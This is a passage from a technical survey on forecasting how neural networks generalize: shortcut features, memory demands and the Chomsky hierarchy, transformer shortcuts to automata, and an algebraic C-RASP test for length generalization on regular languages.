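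Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features. A classifier trained to detect lies will probably learn style if the honest and lying examples also differ in style. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuning towards it, so the prompt's wording belongs in the task specification.

### Decodable features that do less harm

A model can clearly encode a spurious feature without depending on it much. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model, each with about a billion weights, to classify sentences as positive or negative. In one version of the data, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99 per cent of the training sentences followed this pattern, accuracy on ordinary text was 49.0 per cent for Llama and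 60.2 for Gemma, compared with 93.2 and 91.8 without the pattern. In another version, the sentences began with "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" according to their sentiment. Probes could decode this prefix almost perfectly, but Gemma scored 84.2 per cent on ordinary text.

Singh's explanation is about directions. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of the network's activity, so one can compare the direction for the task, $w_c$, with the direction for the shortcut, $w_s$:

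$$\text{entanglement} = \frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert w_s \rVert}.$$

Entanglement is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they line up. In further runs with more data, entanglement at the end of ordinary fine-tuning was 0.28 and 0.23 for capitals but below 0.01 for the prefix. Penalizing entanglement during training raised accuracy on ordinary text by ten percentage points in both models for capitals, but did not help with the prefix.

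Singh measured entanglement while the models were training on the biased data, so the measurement detects a shortcut in progress and doesn't forecast one. Entanglement is also an imperfect guide to how much damage a shortcut does. In Llama, the gap between test sentences with and without the shortcut was 30 points for the prefix but only 15 for a natural shortcut based on word overlap, although entanglement in the deeper layers was roughly 0.1 to 0.15 in both cases.

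### One task, many models

Probes have done well at ranking tasks by how well a single model will generalize on them after fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* started from facts that language models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each continent an arbitrary animal. After fine-tuning on examples such as "Paris: crab", a model that built on its existing knowledge would also give "crab" for Munich. The experiment covered 70 relations in each of 11 models. Within each model, the accuracy of a linear probe before fine-tuning correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with accuracy on new cases afterwards, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the model's ability to recall the original facts. The probe also gave some information about particular mistakes. Its top three answers accounted for 21.5 per cent of the errors, compared with 8.8 per cent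 when the experimenters shuffled the errors among the cases.

Ranking models on a single task has proved harder. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the data. The pretraining text contained geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test examples mixed the two groups.

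Accuracy on the mixed cases ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 models exceeded 0.30. The fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Because the task, architecture, optimiser and data were identical throughout, a level 2 forecast could at best give each model a probability of about 5 per cent of exceeding 0.30. A linear probe applied before fine-tuning did better, as the tenth of models it ranked highest included 7 of the 15. Pretraining loss did not help, as the tenth of models with the lowest loss included only 2.

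Yang and Park also trained two poor models to match the internal activity of a good one, which raised their accuracy on the mixed cases to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to match the good model's outputs left their accuracy at 0.07. This intervention provides some of the causal evidence that Lovering and colleagues lacked, although nobody identified a proxy that the poor models were following in Yang and Park's task.

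A forecast from the specification alone is the same for every model, so it must be wrong about some of them whenever models with the same task prefer different features, as Warstadt and colleagues' models did. But models can also have similar preferences. The ranking of features in the Qwen experiments correlated at 0.82 to 0.92 with the rankings from fine-tuning four other language models, the largest with 32 billion weights. A forecaster might therefore measure a small model and apply the result to a larger one.

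The same experiments roughly compare forecasting from the data with forecasting from the model. A predictor that used only the words in the passages identified the winning feature about 67 per cent of the time, and one based on passage length did so 53 per cent of the time. Predictions from the strengths measured on the model itself were right for 92 per cent of pairs. Word counts are a crude substitute for a formal analysis of the task, so a better structural measure might narrow that gap.

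## Memory demands and what networks learn in their place

A forecaster can often work out from a task's specification how much memory the intended rule needs. A machine that reads its input from left to right, one symbol at a time, has to store only one bit to compute parity, however long the string is. To reverse a string, it has to store every symbol, so its memory must grow with the input. A network without enough memory for the intended rule will have to learn something else.

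### Four kinds of memory

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed, finite number of states. Its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol it reads, so the state is its only memory. The automaton for parity has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A 1 moves it to the other state and a 0 leaves it where it is. We label some states as accepting, and an automaton accepts a string if it is in one of those states after reading the whole string. A *regular language* is the set of all strings that some finite automaton accepts, such as the strings with an odd number of ones.

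Other tasks require extra memory:

| Extra memory | Example task | What the machine has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| None | Parity | Whether the count of ones is odd or even so far |
| Counters, which hold numbers of any size | Bucket sort: put a string of digits from 1 to 5 in order | How many times each digit has occurred |
| A stack, where only the top item is accessible | Reverse a string: aab becomes baa | The whole string, with the latest symbol on top |
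| A tape, where every item is accessible | Duplicate a string: aab becomes aabaab | The whole string, in its original order |

The *Chomsky hierarchy*, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, ranks languages by the machine they require. Regular languages are at the bottom. Context-free languages are next and need a stack. Context-sensitive languages need a tape of limited length, and the languages at the top need an unlimited tape. Each level includes the ones below it. Counters have no level of their own. They can handle all the regular languages but only some of the context-sensitive ones.

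### 20,910 networks on 15 tasks

Delétang and colleagues ran the first large test of forecasting from memory demands. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks: four regular (including parity), four that needed a stack and seven context-sensitive. For every task, they trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 41 to 500. A model's score was the percentage of output symbols it got right, averaged over the test lengths. For each architecture and task, they reported the best score from ten random starts and various settings, and counted 90 per cent or more as successful generalization.

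Three of the architectures corresponded to machines in the hierarchy. A plain recurrent network (RNN) has only its hidden state, like a finite automaton, while a Stack-RNN adds a stack and a Tape-RNN adds a tape. The other two were the LSTM and the transformer. Here are their scores on five of the tasks, where guessing gives 20 on bucket sort and 50 on the rest:

| Task | Memory needed | RNN | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
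|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | Finite | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Parity | Finite | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Bucket sort | Counters | 28 | 78 | 71 | 99 | 92 |
| Reverse string | Stack | 62 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62 |
| Duplicate string | Tape | 50 | 53 | 100 | 58 | 53 |

For the three networks with a counterpart in the hierarchy, the natural forecast is that a network will succeed if its machine is at or above the task's level and fail otherwise. This is right for 40 of the 45 combinations of network and task, whereas always forecasting failure would be right for 23. All 18 forecasts of failure were correct, but 5 of the 27 forecasts of success were wrong, so the hierarchy was more reliable for forecasting failure than success. Besides memory, a network needs enough steps to do the computation. Multiplying binary numbers takes more steps than these networks had, and even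 the Tape-RNN scored only 58.5 on it.

Some of the successful networks seemed to have learned the intended rule. When a Stack-RNN reversed a string, for example, it pushed the symbols onto its stack and then took them off one by one.

These forecasts require knowing the architecture as well as the task, so they belong to level 2. Delétang and colleagues reported the best of many runs, so their scores indicate whether an architecture can learn a task, not how often it will.

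### Where the hierarchy mispredicts

The hierarchy predicts transformer performance poorly. Transformers failed on three of the four regular tasks but succeeded on bucket sort, which needs counters. Treating the transformer as a finite automaton would have given the right forecast on 11 of the 15 tasks, fewer than the 13 from always forecasting failure. The LSTM also succeeded on bucket sort, but earlier theory had established that LSTMs can count.

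Delétang and colleagues suspect that transformers fail because longer strings contain positions that never occurred in training. A transformer's internal activity was quite different on strings of 150 symbols than on strings of 40. The two tasks it passed depend little on position, since the order of the input doesn't matter in bucket sort and even pairs only requires comparing the first and last symbols. But order doesn't matter in parity either, and the transformer failed that task, so position can't be the whole explanation.

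The experiment also doesn't match the theory, because the Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, while these networks had to turn one string into another. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings for 18 languages. To make the task hard, they created many of the invalid strings by slightly editing valid ones. No architecture generalized perfectly on any language beyond the regular ones and Majority, the set of strings with more ones than zeros. The transformer generalized perfectly on fewer languages than the recurrent networks did, so its difficulties were not caused only by the earlier string-to-string setup.

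How a task presents its input can matter as much as the memory it needs. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) used a task in which five people hold balls of different colours and swap them in pairs in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*. There are 120 possible arrangements, so a finite automaton with 120 states can track them. They trained a recurrent transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps and tested it on 11 to 19. It got all five balls right in 90.6 per cent of cases when each swap was a single token and the model received no position information. Accuracy fell to 18.0 per cent when standard position information was added, and to 0.3 per cent when each swap was also spelled out in several tokens.

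An ordinary transformer with a similar amount of computation got 28.1 per cent right under the most favourable of those conditions. On 20 to 40 swaps, a larger recurrent transformer got 35.1 per cent right and a larger ordinary one got 0 per cent. On 40 to 80 swaps, both kinds scored close to chance.

A forecaster therefore needs finer distinctions among the regular languages. According to *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), the classes theorists had used to describe what transformers can express don't explain which regular languages transformers can generalize to longer strings. Newer classifications use a counting language called C-RASP or an algebraic object called the syntactic monoid.

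### Computing many steps at once

An automaton takes one step per symbol, but a transformer may have to process hundreds of symbols in a handful of layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out how it can do this. The trick is to combine changes of state instead of following the state itself. In parity, a 1 means "flip" and a 0 means "keep". Two neighbouring changes combine into one, since two flips make a keep and a flip and a keep make a flip. A network can combine many pairs at the same time. For the string 01101000, this gives:

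1. keep, flip, flip, keep, flip, keep, keep, keep
2. flip, flip, flip, keep
3. keep, flip
4. flip

The single remaining flip means the number of ones is odd. Combining eight symbols this way takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and combining a thousand takes ten rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate every finite automaton like this, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the string's length.

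For some automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with the length of the string. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so a single layer's attention can count the ones, and the rest of the layer can look up whether the count is odd. The lookup has to cover every possible count, so longer strings need a wider layer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that single-layer transformers cannot compute parity, but under different assumptions about the network.

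The general result relies on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which shows that an automaton can be broken down into a chain of simpler ones, each feeding into those after it. Some of these are memory cells that a symbol can overwrite, and the others make only reversible changes. An automaton is *solvable* if its reversible parts break down further into counters that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. A transformer can simulate each memory cell or counter with one layer. The length of the chain depends on the number of states, not the length of the string, so a fixed number of layers is enough.

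The automaton for five people swapping balls has 120 states and is not solvable. No transformer of reasonable size and precision can simulate it at every input length with a fixed number of layers, unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problems that researchers conjecture to be different, are equal. A counter that wraps around after 120 has the same number of states, but one layer is enough to simulate it. The two automata need the same amount of memory but different depths because the algebra of their state changes differs.

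Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, at least one depth gave over 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same length. The theory correctly predicted some differences in difficulty. For example, of two automata with eight states each, the algebraically simpler one took three layers to pass 99 per cent, while the other took six.

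Other results went against the theory. The automaton that tracks even rearrangements of five objects (those made up of an even number of swaps) has 60 states and isn't solvable, but it took only seven layers. The four-object version took ten, although it has only 12 states and is solvable. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger automaton's answers may provide a richer training signal. These figures are the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable. With four layers, the best run on parity scored 100 per cent but the median was only 81.

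### Two senses of "shortcut"

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it needs far fewer layers than the automaton needs steps. An exact solution of this kind gives the right answer on every string of the length it was built for, so on those strings it isn't a shortcut in the sense of a rule that departs from the intended one. "Parallel solution" is a less confusing name for it.

A network that learns only part of a parallel solution may have a shortcut in both senses. For example, a language model that Anil and colleagues fine-tuned on parity seemed to use the number of ones, but it failed on counts outside its training range.

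Liu and colleagues looked for the same weakness in transformers they had trained on 40-bit strings, in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Such strings usually have about 20 ones, and fewer than one in ten million has 36 or more. The test strings were also 40 bits long but had different proportions of ones. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the number of ones moved away from the usual range in training, while an LSTM's stayed at 100 per cent.

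In this case, the theory pointed to a particular proxy, the count of ones, and to the inputs on which it would fail. But it didn't predict that the transformers would do worse on low counts than on high ones. This may be because they had to give the parity after every bit, and in training low counts mostly occurred near the start of a string. Randomly shifting the position labels during training greatly improved performance on low counts.

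The transformers also failed on longer strings. Liu and colleagues fixed both problems by training a transformer to use a written record of the state after each symbol and to attend mainly to recent symbols. The transformer then followed the automaton one step at a time, so it lost the speed of the parallel solution. The written record alone did not improve performance on longer strings.

### What takes the place of the intended rule

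Forecasts based on memory can identify tasks on which a network will miss the intended rule, but their main gap is that they can't identify the rule it will learn instead. For example, a transformer's score of 52 on parity could come from random guessing, a constant answer or a rule that works only for some counts. Researchers have identified the replacement rule in only a few cases.

Language models may learn different methods for the same task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. Some models seemed to combine the rearrangements in groups, as in the parallel solution for parity. Others first computed whether the whole sequence amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then determined which of the remaining arrangements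 was correct. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different methods.

A model's architecture and starting weights influenced which method it learned more than its size did. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models, another family of language models, tended to learn the grouping method if they were pretrained and the odd-or-even method if they were not. Both methods gave perfect answers up to roughly the training length, and then accuracy fell steeply. The grouping method generally stayed accurate at greater lengths. Models using the odd-or-even method could still tell odd from even at some lengths where they got the full arrangement wrong. A forecaster who knew the method could therefore predict something about the wrong answers, but the task specification doesn't determine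 the method.

A transformer may also learn a separate solution for each length. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, looked for this in over 200,000 training runs. They measured how much a network reuses what it learns at one length with a sharing factor,

$$\kappa = \frac{N_2 + N_3 + \dots + N_L}{N_{\text{joint}}},$$

where $N_n$ is the smallest number of examples from which a network can learn strings of length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number it needs to learn all lengths from 2 to $L$ together. A value above 1 means that examples of one length help with others.

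On addition modulo 5, the factor for transformers was about 1 or lower. When they wrote out the running totals, it was 0.28, so learning all the lengths together took more than three times as many examples as learning them separately. The factor for recurrent networks was well above 1, except when they had to write out the running totals after reading the whole input. Networks with low factors were also the ones that failed on lengths outside the training range. This evidence is indirect because it comes from how much data the networks needed, not from their internal workings. If transformers do learn a separate solution for each length, a forecaster can expect them to fail at new lengths but won't know what answers they will give.

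A network can also fail to learn a very simple rule without following any proxy that researchers can identify. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that requires remembering one bit. The input is a series of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a bit. After each "read", the model has to give the bit from the most recent "write". For example, after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0. A two-layer transformer can represent this rule exactly.

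The strings had 512 symbols, or 256 instructions, and 80 per cent of the instructions in training were "ignore". One test set raised that share to 98 per cent, which reduced the frequency of "write" from one in ten instructions to one in a hundred on average. Another set lowered the share of "ignore" to 10 per cent. Each set tested roughly 350,000 reads. A small LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data as the transformers made no errors on either set in any of 100 runs.

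The experimenters trained 10,625 transformers of many sizes and settings. Nearly all that finished learning the task made no errors on new strings like the training ones, but most made occasional errors on the other two sets. The error rate varied between random starts and even between moments in the same training run. Some changes to the training method reduced it at least tenfold, but none reliably eliminated the errors. Including strings from both test distributions in training worked best, but even then only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors.

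The transformers usually got reads right when the latest "write" was far back, and sometimes got them wrong when it was close. This doesn't match one possible proxy, a rule that looks only at the last few instructions, which would fail when the latest "write" was far back. The experimenters suggest that attention may spread too thinly over a long string, or settle firmly on the wrong "write". Either could explain some of the errors, but neither lets a forecaster predict which reads a particular transformer will get wrong.

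## An algebraic test for regular languages

Forecasting which regular languages a transformer will extend to longer strings requires looking at how changes of state combine. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* provides a test that does this, and a computer can run it on any regular language before any training. The calculation uses only the language, but the forecast applies only to transformers, so the test belongs to level 2.

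### Changes of state as an algebra

A *monoid* is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the same set. The grouping does not matter, so $(xy)z = x(yz)$, and one element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. The whole numbers from 0 upwards form a monoid under addition, with 0 as the identity. The two changes in the parity automaton, "keep" and "flip", also form a monoid, with "keep" as the identity.

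Every regular language has a *syntactic monoid*, defined using the smallest automaton that recognises the language. Each string has a list of where the automaton ends up from each possible starting state. Strings with the same list count as one element, and combining two elements means reading one string after the other. The monoid is finite because a finite automaton has only finitely many such lists. For parity, the strings 1, 111 and 0100 are all the same element, flip.

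An *idempotent* is an element $e$ with $ee = e$, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by one degree is not. A monoid is *aperiodic* if every element, repeated enough times, reaches a point where further repetition changes nothing. Parity's monoid is not aperiodic, because repeated flips alternate forever.

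The memory cell that transformers sometimes misread in the flip-flop experiments has a monoid with three elements: do nothing, write 0 and write 1. When one write follows another, only the later one takes effect. The monoid is aperiodic, and all three elements are idempotent.

### Programs that count

C-RASP is a small programming language in which every line has a value at every position of the string. A line can check which symbol is at the current position, or count how many positions so far satisfied an earlier line. It can also add and subtract counts, compare them, and combine true-or-false values with "and", "or" and "not". Checking whether a string has more ones than zeros takes a single comparison of two counts. C-RASP has no instruction for looking up the most recent symbol of a given kind.

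Transformers can count easily. An attention head that spreads its attention evenly over all the positions so far computes the fraction of them that have some property.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that an idealized learner generalizes to longer strings on every task that C-RASP can express. The learner is given the correct answers for all strings up to length $n/2$. Among the transformers that fit those answers, it selects one that is close to the simplest by a particular measure. Once $n$ is large enough, that transformer is right on all strings up to length $n$. The theorem does not specify how large $n$ must be, and gradient training may not find the same transformer. The evidence that transformers fail on tasks outside C-RASP comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

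To forecast from this result, we have to know whether a C-RASP program exists for the task. We can prove that one exists by writing it, but failing to write one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Which regular languages have a counting program

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* proves exactly which regular languages C-RASP can express. The building block is a counter that moves up and down between fixed limits and fails permanently if it goes past them. Such a counter can check that brackets match and are never nested more than, say, three deep. A regular language is in C-RASP exactly when one can build its syntactic monoid from a chain of these counters, in which each counter can use the values of the ones before it. The approach resembles the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, but that theorem uses memory cells and reversible parts, neither of which C-RASP can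 express.

A simpler condition rules out many languages. Every regular language in C-RASP has an aperiodic monoid in which no two different idempotents can each be turned into the other by appending symbols. (Algebraists put elements that can be turned into each other this way in the same R-class, so each R-class may contain at most one idempotent.)

The reason for the second part becomes clear from a short calculation. Suppose that $e$ and $f$ are two such idempotents, with $f = ex$ and $e = fy$ for some strings $x$ and $y$. Then

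$$ef = e(ex) = ex = f, \qquad fe = f(fy) = fy = e.$$

Whichever of $e$ and $f$ comes last determines the result, so they behave like the two write operations of a memory cell. The condition therefore rules out hidden memory cells, and aperiodicity rules out hidden wrap-around counters such as parity.

Passing this condition doesn't guarantee that a language is in C-RASP. The full decision procedure looks for counts one at a time. Each new count must stay within fixed limits, separate elements that the earlier counts could not, and be independent of those counts. Only finitely many counts can be independent, so the search must end. The language is in C-RASP exactly when the counts found by then separate all the elements.

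The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the monoid. But the monoid can be far larger than the automaton, since an automaton with $n$ states can have up to $n^n$ different changes of state, which is nearly 17 million for eight states.

### Two similar languages, worked by hand

The language $(ab+aabb)^*$ consists of all strings made by joining any number of blocks, each either ab or aabb. In $(ab+bbaa)^*$ the blocks are ab and bbaa. The two look almost the same, but only the second is in C-RASP.

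Here is the smallest automaton for $(ab+aabb)^*$, leaving out the state it enters for good after an illegal symbol:

| State | Read so far in this block | Next symbol a | Next symbol b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | go to 1 | illegal |
| 1 | a | go to 2 | go to 0 |
| 2 | aa | illegal | go to 3 |
| 3 | aab | illegal | go to 0 |

The string ba takes state 1 to 0 and back to 1, and it takes state 3 to 0 and then 1. It is illegal from the other two states. Reading ba again changes nothing, so it is an idempotent. The string baab sends both 1 and 3 to state 3, so it is also an idempotent. Appending ab to ba gives baab, and appending ba to baab gives baabba, which sends both 1 and 3 to state 1 and is therefore the same element as ba. The condition fails because the automaton contains a memory cell in which ba writes "1" and baab writes "3".

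The automaton for $(ab+bbaa)^*$ has one more state:

| State | Read so far in this block | Next symbol a | Next symbol b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | go to 1 | go to 2 |
| 1 | a | illegal | go to 0 |
| 2 | b | illegal | go to 3 |
| 3 | bb | go to 4 | illegal |
| 4 | bba | go to 0 | illegal |

In this automaton, neither letter takes two different states to the same legal state, and so longer strings don't either. An idempotent must then leave unchanged every state from which it is legal. If each of two idempotents can be turned into the other by appending symbols, they are legal from the same states, because appending symbols never makes an illegal string legal. They therefore have the same effect and are the same element.

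We still need to check aperiodicity. Let $h$ be the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. On legal strings, $h$ is 0, 1, −1, −2 and −1 in states 0 to 4. If repeating a string moved the automaton around a cycle of different states, the string would have to leave $h$ unchanged, so it could only swap states 2 and 4, the only states with equal $h$. But only b is legal from state 2 and only a from state 4, so no such string exists and the language passes.

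Passing is not proof of membership, but a C-RASP program for this language is short enough to write down. Let $D$ be the number of b's that brought $h$ to −2, minus the number of a's that brought $h$ to 0. A string is in the language exactly when:

- $h$ is between −2 and 1 at every position;
- $D$ is 0 or 1 at every position;
- $h$ is 0 at the end.

The count $D$ is needed to separate states 2 and 4, since $h$ is −1 in both. $D$ is 0 in state 2 and 1 in state 4.

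Nothing similar works for $(ab+aabb)^*$. Because $h$ is 1 in both state 1 and state 3, another count would have to separate them. To stay bounded, that count must have the same value every time the automaton returns to state 0, since otherwise repeating a block would push it past the limit. From either state, the automaton returns to state 0 by reading b at the same value of $h$, so the count changes by the same amount. The count must therefore have been equal in states 1 and 3. Any count built on these has the same problem, so the decision procedure stops here and reports failure. Unbounded counts don't help either, because a program's comparisons can't distinguish their values on long strings.

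*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* opens with this pair. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols did much better on one language than on the other when tested on strings of up to 150, and the algebra correctly predicts which one.

### The test on 125 languages

The full experiment covered 125 regular languages. A random generator produced 100 of them, and the rest came mostly from earlier studies. The experimenters adjusted the generator so that some languages would be expressible in C-RASP and others would not. A forecaster who always predicted failure would therefore have been wrong about many of them.

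For each language, they trained small GPT-2 models to output the automaton's state after every symbol in strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. On languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths. On the others it collapsed, usually soon after length 50. The pattern held with ten times as much training data, and also with 50 more complicated languages and training strings of up to 200 symbols.

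This result is cleaner than the one the Chomsky hierarchy gave for transformers, and the forecast had no parameters that could be fitted to the results. But several choices in the experiment limit what a forecaster can conclude from it.

The experimenters tried 54 combinations of model size and learning rate for each language, and more if none of these learned the training lengths perfectly. Among the combinations that did, they kept the one that was most accurate on the longest test strings. They then trained from up to 1,000 random starts, stopping once five had learned the training lengths perfectly, and reported the best of the five as well as the average. This makes the failures more convincing, because even the most favourable settings didn't produce a model that generalized on a language outside C-RASP. But the successes are less informative, because they don't show how likely a single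 model trained with ordinary settings is to generalize.

The models also received no position information, unlike most language models. Adding it enlarges the set of languages on which transformers should generalize, and nobody has yet found a decision procedure for the larger set. The experimenters did not use an existing benchmark of regular languages because many of its languages depend on patterns of neighbouring symbols, which C-RASP cannot express without position information.

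They also placed a separator after every symbol and asked the model for the state only at the separators. Without them, a model could sometimes read the state off the last symbol. To recognise strings that end in b, for example, it only has to check whether the last symbol is b. The syntactic monoid of that language contains a memory cell, so the algebraic test forecasts failure on a task that is trivial in practice. The experimenters defend the separators by arguing that good state tracking should still work after symbols that do nothing are inserted. If the strings in the example may also contain a do-nothing symbol e, the monoid stays the same, but the last symbol is no longer enough to determine the state, and the task becomes hard for transformers.

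A forecaster who applied the algebra to ordinary inputs would therefore raise some false alarms. The even pairs task also fails the idempotent condition, but it was the only regular task on which the transformers tested by Delétang and colleagues succeeded.

It also matters whether a model has to accept or reject whole strings or report the state after each symbol. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), Li and Cotterell suggested that transformers consistently fail outside a narrower class, the R-trivial languages. In these languages, no two different elements can each be turned into the other by appending symbols. But they tested only three languages in C-RASP that are not R-trivial, and their models had to accept or reject whole strings.

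The accuracies on the 125 languages don't identify the rule that a failing transformer follows, but the algebra suggests counting as a candidate. In $(ab+aabb)^*$, counting cannot separate states 1 and 3, so a transformer that relies on counts should confuse those two states in particular. Checking this would require breaking down its errors by state.

### Four levels of variable assignment

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) applies the same algebra to something closer to programming. Its benchmark, StateBench, gives a model a list of assignments to between 2 and 16 variables and asks for their final values. The kind of assignment allowed determines the level:

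| Level | What an assignment can do | Example | Most complex part needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a constant once | `let x = 4` | A switch that stays on |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite a value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | A memory cell |
| Solvable | Change a variable using its own value | `x = x + 5` | A wrap-around counter |
| General | Use another variable's value | swap `x` and `y` | Rearrangements such as the five swapped balls |

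Each level includes the ones above it in the table. The regular languages in C-RASP include all the R-trivial ones and some of the aperiodic ones, but not the memory cell.

The experimenters generated each problem at the general level, then derived a version for each of the other levels by replacing swaps with additions, plain values, or each variable's starting value. The four versions have the same number of variables and assignments, so differences in accuracy between levels don't come from length.

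They trained models with 275 million weights on lists of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Besides transformers, they tested Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network that updates a table of numbers at each step, and hybrids of the two. The main results were:

- Transformers learned the R-trivial and aperiodic levels well at the training lengths. Without position information, their accuracy started to drop as soon as the lists got longer than in training. With a standard form of position information, it held up to roughly ten times the training length. On the general level, they didn't fully learn even the training lengths.
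- Gated DeltaNet generalized perfectly on the first three levels. On the general level it was perfect at the training lengths, and one version held up to about ten times that length.
- The hybrids behaved much like Gated DeltaNet.

The order of difficulty matched the algebraic prediction, but transformers did not succeed as forecast. C-RASP can express every R-trivial language, so a transformer without position information should have generalized on the easiest level, but it was the first to fail. This does not strictly violate Huang and colleagues' guarantee, because 256 assignments may be too few for it to take effect. In the test on 125 languages, models had generalized on similar tasks up to ten times the training length, but those models were much smaller, tracked a single automaton, and were the best of many. Nobody has established which of these differences matters.

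### Precision, and a limit that rounding removes

Gated DeltaNet succeeded on the solvable level, contradicting an earlier forecast that it would fail. Even the version whose updates have no negative eigenvalues generalized perfectly on tasks that need wrap-around counters. This version can shrink parts of its memory or leave them alone, but it cannot reverse their sign. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025) had proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that such a network cannot compute parity.

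The earlier proof assumed exact arithmetic, and computers round. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an example with a memory of two numbers, in which every product is rounded to two decimal places. Each time the network reads a 1, it multiplies its memory by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the memory starts at (0.12, 0.15) and reads a 1, its first new number is 0.36 × 0.12 + 0.48 × 0.15. The products, 0.0432 and 0.072, round to 0.04 and 0.07, which add up to 0.11. The second new number is 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. Another 1 takes (0.11, 0.16) back to (0.12, 0.15), so the memory alternates between two values and records whether the number of ones is odd or even. With exact arithmetic, the first 1 would move the memory to (0.1152, 0.1536) and later ones would leave it there, because $A$ is idempotent.

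The example proves that rounding removes the theoretical limit, but the trained networks may not have used rounding in this way, so the reason for their success is still unknown.

Precision also changes what transformers can express. The known results for regular languages are:

| Precision of the transformer's numbers | Regular languages it can express |
|---|---|
| Fixed everywhere | The R-trivial ones |
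| Fixed, except while attention adds up its inputs | Those in C-RASP |
| Growing with the logarithm of the input length, with an idealized form of attention | The solvable ones, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |

Even the top row depends on how the transformer adds rounded numbers. With one common method, a fixed-precision transformer can recognize some languages that are not R-trivial. A forecaster who specifies the architecture but not its arithmetic can therefore reach any of three answers.

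### The unproved assumption

The bottom row relies on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if their gates can take majority votes among any number of inputs. In NC¹, each gate takes only two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Transformers with this level of precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. Tracking five swapped balls is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so these transformers cannot solve it if the conjecture holds.

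Both *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, from August 2026, and the StateBench paper, from November, still assume that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. AI systems have recently settled several old questions in complexity theory. For example, Anthropic's AI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. But according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, and TC⁰ and NC¹ are traditional classes.

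Even if the two classes turned out to be equal, the C-RASP forecast would still be that a transformer trained on short sequences of swaps fails on long ones, because neither the characterization nor the decision procedure assumes that the classes differ.

### Pretrained models

All the networks so far learned a single task from scratch. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* cites Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues' *Born a Transformer Always a Transformer?* (2025) as evidence that pretraining does not remove the limits, and that C-RASP ultimately bounds what language models can do as well. Pretraining might have been expected to help because it can include a great deal of code, in which many variables change.

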